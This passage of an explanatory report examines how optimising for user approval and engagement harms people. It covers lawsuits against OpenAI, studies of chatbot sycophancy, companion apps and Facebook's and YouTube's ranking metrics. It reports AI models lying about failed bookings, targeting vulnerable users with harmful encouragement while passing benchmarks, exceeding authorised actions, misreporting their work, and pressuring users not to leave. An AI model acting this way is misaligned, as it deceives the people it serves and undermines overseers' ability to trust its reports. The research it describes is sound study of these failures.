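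Florida joined the litigation in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight states share the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. So the eight suits are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent investigations.

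The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also argue that some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that the company was trying to manipulate users, "juice engagement" and build dependency. According to the Platformer report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing their delusions, giving them dangerous medical advice and helping them plan violence.

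Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to earn users' trust and "further engagement". The state also calls the chatbot addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Oregon followed on November 17 with a claim for at least $2.035 billion. The state argues that ChatGPT's human-like design makes children emotionally dependent on it (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that no particular incident in Oregon prompted the suit, and that Attorney General Dan Rayfield said it arose from incidents across the country.

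OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its protections for young people, including parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026. Oregon's lawyers allege that users can easily bypass the safeguards in the teen version, and that it did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide or self-harm.

All of these claims are allegations that the companies' critics have yet to prove in court. The journalists' reporting supports parts of the argument about engagement. OpenAI tracked daily use closely, training on users' choices helped to increase it, and some staff warned of the danger. None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders wanted a sycophantic model to increase use. OpenAI withdrew the April update and chose a less warm default model in August, which counts against the simplest version of that claim. More plausibly, OpenAI trained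 for users' approval, welcomed the growth and was slow to look for the harm.

The courts may never settle whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create dependency. The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, the approach that had recently brought them a settlement with Meta, and they could win by showing only that OpenAI misled people about safety.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promise of May 2025

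In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the actions users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

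After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. It kept that promise here, even though it meant giving up a more capable model. Usage data might well have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra, since a log of completed tasks may not show that an agent overstepped its permissions to finish them. OpenAI found these faults before release because, unlike in April 2025, it had tests for them.

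The cancellation offers little evidence about OpenAI's other promise, to let testers' judgement overrule good A/B test results. Jain cited poor results on two formal evaluations, which are easier to act on than a few testers' sense that a model feels off. Neither evaluation tested for sycophancy, and none of the accounts mentions an A/B test in which users preferred GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has not yet shown publicly that it would hold back a popular model because its own staff find it too flattering.

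OpenAI had other reasons to be careful about agents that exceed their authority. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a November suit about the testing of agents, alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. After such an incident, releasing a model that was worse at staying within its permissions would have been hard to defend. Flattery seldom causes a sudden emergency for another company, so it carries less of this risk.

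Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same objection applies to the voluntary promise of May 2025.

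## Whether users rate harmful answers highly

In OpenAI's A/B test, users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company has published no figures comparing their ratings with any harm. Other researchers have measured both ratings and harm, in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and in controlled experiments. In most of these studies, the more harmful answers got higher ratings.

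### Ratings of disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might leave people less in control of their own lives. By its definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower, on a four-step scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened.

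| Category | Example of severe potential | Sign that the harm happened | Thumbs-up rate where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | The user adopts the false belief, or acts on it | Above the overall rate |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only Claude to judge right and wrong | The user adopts a judgement that isn't their own, often with regret | Below the overall rate |
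| Action distortion | The user hands Claude decisions across many areas of life | The user acts on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret | Below the overall rate |

The researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

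Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't merely a result of people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

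Where harm had visibly happened, ratings differed by the type of harm. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Ratings of conversations like these were well below the overall rate. Other users had come to believe in conspiracies, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. Their ratings stayed above the overall rate, and most of them still held the belief and thought Claude had helped them see the truth.

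A rating can therefore reveal little beyond the harms a user has recognised by the time they give it. In an invented example, 80% of users approve of an ordinary answer. A flattering but harmful answer wins approval from 90% of users who don't notice the harm and 20% of those who do. If a share h of users notice, the harmful answer's approval rate is 0.9 − 0.7h, which is higher than the ordinary answer's when h is below one in seven.

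The contrast between false beliefs and regretted actions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers often identified harm from user reactions that can also affect the rating. They often recognised a harmful action by the user's regret, which makes a thumbs-up unlikely, and a false belief by a grateful remark such as "you've opened my eyes". Someone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude would not be counted among the harmed. The higher ratings for conversations with disempowering potential are stronger evidence, since that classification depends less on the user's reaction.

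A single rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Many of the flagged conversations also ran to dozens of exchanges. Users who dislike the replies may leave long before that, which would raise the average rating of the long conversations that remain.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would pass this preference on to Claude. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best from larger and larger subsets. If it favoured disempowering answers, its picks should have included more of them as the subsets grew. The share of disempowering picks hardly changed. Raw thumbs data would have pushed Claude towards such answers, while this reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged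 them.

### Flattering advice

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, because researchers decide which answer each person gets. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States. The researchers first showed that ordinary chatbots flatter users, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong, but eleven leading models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

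In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, or 25%. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where the sense of being right rose by 43% and 62% and willingness to make amends fell by 21% and 28%. In letters to the other person in the dispute, half of the participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the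 rest.

The same participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted the approving model 6 to 9% more. In the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They didn't seem to realise it was flattering them. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people described the approving model as fair or objective about as often as the disapproving one.

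According to the instructions in the preprint, one version had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Low ratings for the second could simply reflect people's dislike of an adviser who condemns them whatever they say. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They also deliberately picked ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct.

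Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering model with a neutral version, in which a second pass of the model removed any validating language from its answers. Among 391 people who discussed a personal problem with one version or the other, the flattering version got higher ratings, by about half a standard deviation for emotional support and almost three-quarters for validation, but similar ratings for practical advice. In another experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

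People still prefer flattery in a fairer comparison, but the harm to their judgement is less certain. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with the flattering version, people blamed the other party no more, and considered that party's perspective no less, than after one with the neutral version. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from the disapproving version, which could have prompted people to reconsider. But Cheng's team asked how much people felt in the right, which is not quite the same as how much they blamed the other party.

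Ibrahim and colleagues did find harm over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it twelve times over three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering version felt nearly as understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than people with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. The difference is small, and ratings of the chatbot would not reveal it because they don't measure how satisfied users are with their friends and family.

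### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Session length can mislead in a similar way. Companion apps offer AI characters for friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps and end each one with a farewell.

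On five of the apps, 37% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others claimed the user was neglecting the companion or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this, so companion apps evidently don't have to. The audit can't establish whether the other companies designed these replies or their models learned them in training.

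De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, after which people could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. On average, those who got a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four cruder replies, including a plea not to leave and one in which the character grabs the user by the arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

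The extra 82 seconds makes a 15-minute session about 9% longer, which a company could easily mistake for a sign of a better product. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint of one more thing raised curiosity to about 68 points out of 100, against 51 after a plain goodbye, but did not change expected enjoyment. With the cruder replies, some people wrote back because they were angry. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and a message count would record replies such as "you can't stop me" as engagement.

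De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to read one of the exchanges and rate how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after the grab by the arm and 70 after the plea. It was 43 after the hint of one more thing, which is not significantly different from the neutral reply. If real users behave as these people predicted, a company that relied on later departures to detect manipulation would remove the crude tactics and keep the hint, which works best.

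These results come from single conversations and stated intentions about a fictional app, so they don't show that such tactics keep people using an app for months. A user who has heard "one more thing" every night for a week may start to ignore it.

### Training on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly training on ratings can go wrong, using other language models to simulate the users. It appeared about five months before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update with its thumbs-up reward signal.

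The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, whereas many other methods need side-by-side preferences. Chat products collect plenty of these good or bad labels.

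Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. In conversations resembling therapy, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to give it.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy users more realistic by having only 2% reward harmful encouragement and the other 98% reward sound advice. The model learned to use details in the conversation to identify the vulnerable 2%, and it gave them harmful encouragement while still advising everyone else properly.

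The arithmetic explains why such a small minority is enough. If R_v is the average reward from vulnerable users and R_o the average from all others, training maximizes

0.02 × R_v + 0.98 × R_o.

A model that can't tell vulnerable users from others earns the most reward by giving everyone sound advice. If it can tell them apart, it can maximize its reward from each group separately, and the highest-reward answer to a vulnerable user is the harmful one, whether such users are 2% of the population or 50%. When fewer users are vulnerable, the model has fewer examples to learn from, but it gains just as much from each vulnerable user once it learns to identify them.

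Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem when 2% of users were vulnerable. The trained model scored no worse than the original, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but reduced the harm very little. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

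The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the vulnerable ones to reward harm, so developers can't use the experiment to estimate how many of their own users would do the same. The models were also small by current standards, although Williams and colleagues saw the same tendency in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The incentive to give such users harmful answers still carries over to real products, because it depends only on some users rewarding those answers and the model being able to recognise those users. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed suggest that some real users reward harmful answers.

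### Who rates, how long the appeal lasts, and the value of warmth

Users choose whether to rate their conversations, so those who do may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues warn that their rated sample may contain more problematic conversations than ordinary traffic does. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential also rose during 2025, and they couldn't determine whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. But Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues asked every participant for a rating, and flattering answers still got higher ratings, so selective rating can't explain those results. If a developer trains on ratings that users chose to give, those raters shape the model for everybody, even if they are unrepresentative.

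A more serious objection is that people may soon tire of what they like at first. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a version of Meta's Llama model every weekday for four weeks. They controlled its friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activations. They multiplied the pattern by values from −1 to 1 to produce five versions, from cold and formal to intensely eager for a relationship.

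People thought the friendly and cold versions equally helpful throughout, but on the first day they found the friendly ones 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, so a short A/B test would overestimate how much users will like a friendlier model a month later.

Attachment, however, increased over the month, as people became sadder about their conversations ending, and the increase was steeper with the friendlier versions. Those versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but the four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health. If people can want a chatbot more even as they like it less, they may keep returning while rating it lower, and a developer who relies on retention would not notice the problem.

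The appeal of flattery seems to last longer than that of friendliness. Over the three weeks of the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the flattering version as more helpful and understanding than the neutral one, and increasingly felt that it understood them. People may tire of a chatty manner sooner than of agreement about their own problems, though the two studies used different models and comparisons. In both, the researchers scheduled the conversations, so attendance is little evidence of whether people would have come back unprompted. The best evidence on that is still the higher return rate in OpenAI's A/B test.

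Some people also have good reasons to reward a warm answer. Participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues felt better after talking to the flattering version, and a warm answer can give someone the comfort they want after a bad day. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. A high rating therefore doesn't prove that an answer was harmful or beneficial.

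Experiments suggest, though, that warmth can be separated from agreement. Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the verdict of replies in one experiment. The verdict had a large effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a friendly, informal tone had no significant effect on either. Kirk and colleagues found that people liked moderately friendly versions best and the most intense ones less. A developer could therefore keep much of the warmth that people enjoy while removing the false agreement, but not by relying on thumbs-ups, because users give them for both.

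Anthropic has measured Claude's responses instead. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description of a classifier that checks whether Claude pushes back, keeps its position when challenged and praises ideas only as much as they deserve. Anthropic applied it to conversations in which people sought personal guidance, drawn from a sample of about 639,000 conversations. The classifier labelled 9% of the guidance conversations sycophantic overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then created training data for such conversations, and the rate in relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

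## Facebook's news feed

Facebook's news feed uses machine learning to predict how each user will respond to a post. It ranked posts partly by reactions that could mean the user disliked them, and from 2017 to 2020 its formula gave an angry-face reaction more weight than a "like". Staff found that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook did not stop rewarding those reactions until September 2020.

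Much of what outsiders know about this comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. The documents describe what staff found and proposed in more detail than why executives accepted or rejected those proposals.

### The interaction score

During 2017, people commented on, liked and reshared Facebook posts less and less. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company feared users might eventually leave. The head of News Feed responded in January 2018 by announcing in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would favour posts that start conversations between people. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it, because research suggested that interacting with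 friends was better for well-being than passively watching videos.

Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff built the first version in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also used earlier experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write after receiving extra likes or comments. The score therefore partly measured what kept people posting rather than what they found meaningful.

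A like earned one point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment was significant if it contained at least about five different words. Metz reports that a reply to an event invitation earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

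To rank posts by such a score, the system has to predict how likely each interaction is. If p is the predicted chance of an interaction, w its points and c the closeness multiplier, a post's expected score is c × Σ(w × p). The table compares a friend's holiday photo with a furious political post from a group, either of which might top someone's feed. The probabilities are invented, and the multiplier of 1 for a friend is assumed.

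| Interaction | Points | Photo: chance | Photo: expected points | Political post: chance | Political post: expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 2% | 0.02 |
| "Love" reaction | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 0% | 0 |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 0% | 0 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Sum | | | 0.70 | | 1.62 |
| After closeness multiplier | | × 1 | **0.70** | × 0.5 | **0.81** |

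The political post scores higher than the photo, even though the user is fifteen times as likely to like the photo and the group multiplier halves the political post's score. Most of the political post's points come from comments, and a five-word insult counts as much as a five-word congratulation.

The real feed was far more complicated and used more than 10,000 signals, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). One of them, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again.

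### What the metrics showed and what staff saw

The new score did what Facebook wanted. Metz quotes an internal note from November 2019 saying it had been "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including comments and likes, daily users and revenue. According to the note, people also spent more time looking at their feeds, but Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. These accounts may refer to different measures or periods.

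Facebook reacted quickly where the MSI score hurt its metrics. In April 2018 staff found that the score was reducing daily use among people with Android phones in India. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the feed would rely less on MSI and show more recommended video.

In surveys in the summer of the same year, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while his company's other work went unnoticed. He cited a post about things white people are "guilty of saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Facebook researcher then checked links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites, and found that posts with more negative comments also got more clicks.

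Political parties adapted too. One party in Poland told Facebook that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new formula. Publishers and parties both had an interest in blaming Facebook, but the company's own data scientists similarly found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares.

None of this establishes how much the score changed society. In a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook argued that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where Facebook is popular. Experiments on users can't settle the question either. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between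 users with the new ranking and a group that went without it for six months. Changes to ranking rarely affect such broad measures enough to detect. An experiment on individual users would also miss what happened in Poland, where a party changed what it posted for everybody.

### From five points to none

In 2017, before the interaction score existed, Facebook gave each of its emoji reactions five times the value of a like. An employee asked at the time whether this would fill the feed with more "controversial than agreeable content" (Nieman Lab, 2021). In 2018 the company cut all the reactions to four points.

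In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, low-quality news and toxic posts. From July, staff circulated proposals to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. A later version kept "love" and "sad" at four points because they were safer. Merrill and Oremus report that someone stopped the worldwide change at the last minute. A staff member later explained that the company had chosen to be cautious because it didn't want to distinguish between emotions. Others raised the idea again that year, and one proposed removing the angry button, but the weights didn't change.

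Facebook tried to demote harmful posts individually. If a classifier flagged a post as bad, the system could halve its score. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score that high would still leave the post at the top of a feed.

In 2020 further research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, and Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points. That September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Metz found that the communications department had been asked whether zero or half a point for anger would be more "externally defendable".

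With these weights, and all else equal, the two invented posts switch places. At 1.5 points per reaction, the political post still leads the photo by 0.67 to 0.63. After September, the photo leads by 0.64 to 0.61.

Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these effects. Facebook also changed other parts of the score at about the same time, for instance by ignoring single-character comments, so the change to the angry weight may not explain all of the effects.

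Critics reasonably argue that the Washington Post's coverage overemphasized anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the headline suggests Facebook singled out anger, when all five reactions had the same weight. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so it did far more to promote posts. An internal document from 2020 lists 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" reactions a week. At five points per reaction, "angry" would have supplied less than 2% of the combined points from these three.

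A small share of points can still matter if it falls mostly on harmful posts, as Facebook's data scientists had found. The same figures help to explain why Facebook lost so little by removing those points. It would probably have lost about as little in 2019, when staff first proposed the change.

### Posts that users called bad for the world

In November 2020 Facebook staff reported on a more direct attempt to reduce harmful content. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis in which this pattern was especially strong among the 1 or 2% of posts with the greatest reach.

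The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and ran two experiments with it.

1. The feed demoted such posts strongly. People saw less objectionable content, but they opened Facebook less often. The team's summary calls the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions".
2. The feed demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable content stayed in people's feeds, and neither sessions nor time spent fell.

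Facebook approved the second version. Roose and colleagues don't say how much sessions fell with the first version, so outsiders can't judge what the company would have given up by approving it.

Users' answers are also an imperfect measure of harm, since someone might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world. A strong demotion could have hidden some such posts, which is an argument for the weaker version. But according to the summary, Facebook tried something else because of the effect on sessions.

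The experiments followed the usual launch rule with the roles reversed, since the team wanted to reduce harm and used sessions as the guardrail. Facebook seems to have allowed almost no decline in sessions.

Zuckerberg had stated a similar condition in April 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed that the feed stop favouring posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook was already doing this for political and health posts, after early tests showed it reduced false content. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

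A feed that ranks posts by their expected score already uses the order that gives the highest predicted total, so moving a post down for any other reason must lower that total. The more comments a harmful post attracts, the more demoting it lowers the total. To reduce harm without lowering the total much, staff had to look for harmful posts that contributed little to the score, or persuade the company to change the score itself, as it did with the angry reaction.

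The weaker demotion and the reduced weight on angry reactions both lowered harm without lowering use. Facebook rejected the stronger demotion, which reduced harm further. In these cases, Facebook accepted a fix once it did not lower the metric, although the emoji proposals had also stalled for other reasons.

Facebook sometimes went further. In August 2021 it announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. By then users had said in surveys that they wanted less politics, and the company had faced months of criticism over the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

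### Executives' other reasons

A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, told the Times that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent. He added that the employees who had spoken to the paper had no authority over such decisions. His statement is compatible with the experiments, because the metric that fell was sessions rather than time spent, and because a fall in use can be decisive without being the only consideration.

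Executives also objected to proposals for reasons unrelated to how much people used the site. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal article by Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), describes a 2017 proposal, "Sparing Sharing", to reduce the influence of hyperactive users, who were more partisan than average and sometimes seemed to be bots or people working in shifts. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, worried that it would hurt publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved the proposal but cut its strength by 80%.

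Many such changes would have affected conservative publishers most, at a time when Republicans were accusing Facebook of bias. Sources told Roose and colleagues that this was why policy executives vetoed a tool to notify people who had interacted with false news, and restricted another that demoted posts attracting hateful comments. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that, saying the first tool had worked less well than hoped and the second could punish publishers for their followers' comments or let opponents sabotage a page by flooding it with abuse.

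Rosen's second objection is serious, because people do exploit ranking rules once they know them. Facebook's leaders also complained that reporters had focused on the proposals the company rejected. Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, says that the company's research led to dozens of other changes, and Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accuses the Journal of attributing false motives to the company. Both replies make it harder to treat every rejected proposal as a choice of growth over safety, but they don't account for the first "bad for the world" experiment, where the team itself said the problem was a drop in sessions.

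### The feed after the 2020 election

Days after the US presidential election of November 2020, staff told Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading widely. He agreed to an emergency increase in the weight of "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook gave every news publisher and that normally had little influence on the feed. The change made CNN, NPR and The New York Times more visible and partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible.

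Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Executives said they had always meant it to be temporary. Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources* reports that Facebook confirmed in December that it had reversed the change. The effect on time spent was still unclear when Roose and colleagues wrote about the change, so the reversal is weaker evidence that Facebook was concerned about usage than the "bad for the world" experiments are.

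In a 2021 memo, Facebook defended its decision to withdraw its emergency measures. It compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. For example, a limit on live videos about the election had also restricted many unrelated videos. The company kept some measures until February 2021 and made others permanent, including no longer recommending political groups.

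The quality score was a less crude tool than the limit on live video, and the memo doesn't explain why the feed couldn't have kept some of the extra weight it gave the score. But keeping it permanently would have meant Facebook continually judging which news organisations deserve an audience, which many people would oppose regardless of the effect on sessions.

### Fewer notifications, and use that recovers

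Facebook might have rejected some fixes that would eventually have increased use. In one experiment lasting over a year, it sent people only the notifications it considered relevant to them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. A company that stopped the test early would have concluded that the extra notifications were good for business.

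Facebook removed some quality filters from the feeds of a random group of users. The filters that mattered most had demoted clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that after two years the users were less active than everybody else.

Such reversals are unusual. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts thought published examples make reversals look more common than they are, because surprising results attract attention. At Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But the experts said reversals are more likely in a few areas, including changes to content quality, and demoting posts that users call bad for the world is such a change.

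Some effects on daily use also appear slowly. The experts said that a change in social media ranking may take about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test shows 1 − 2^(−14/30), or about 28%, of it. Noise could easily hide a gradual gain from a better feed, while the test would show the full immediate loss from people no longer opening the app to follow an argument.

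The fall in sessions in the first "bad for the world" experiment is therefore poor evidence of what strong demotion would have done to Facebook's business over two years. The fall might have reversed, as happened with notifications, or persisted, as most effects do. Roose and colleagues do not mention a longer test of the strong version, only the weaker version that Facebook chose.

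## YouTube's recommendations

YouTube, which Google owns, has replaced its main measure of success more than once, whereas Facebook mostly changed the weights inside a single score. YouTube moved from clicks to viewing time in 2012 and later added viewers' answers to surveys. Since 2019 it has also limited recommendations of certain videos, however well they score.

### From clicks to watch time

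In early 2011 YouTube was using machine learning to get as many clicks as possible, and views were soaring. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that when staff studied how people used the site, they found many users hopping quickly from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight. Each disappointment led to another view, much as Bing's faulty search results had led to more queries.

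On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the main factor in its recommendations. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared counting clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. In a later post, YouTube said the old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks rather than those that kept viewers engaged.

Views fell by about 20% in a day. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge, was alarmed until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and watching for longer. Some creators, including one who had quit his job to make misleading videos, phoned to complain about lost income.

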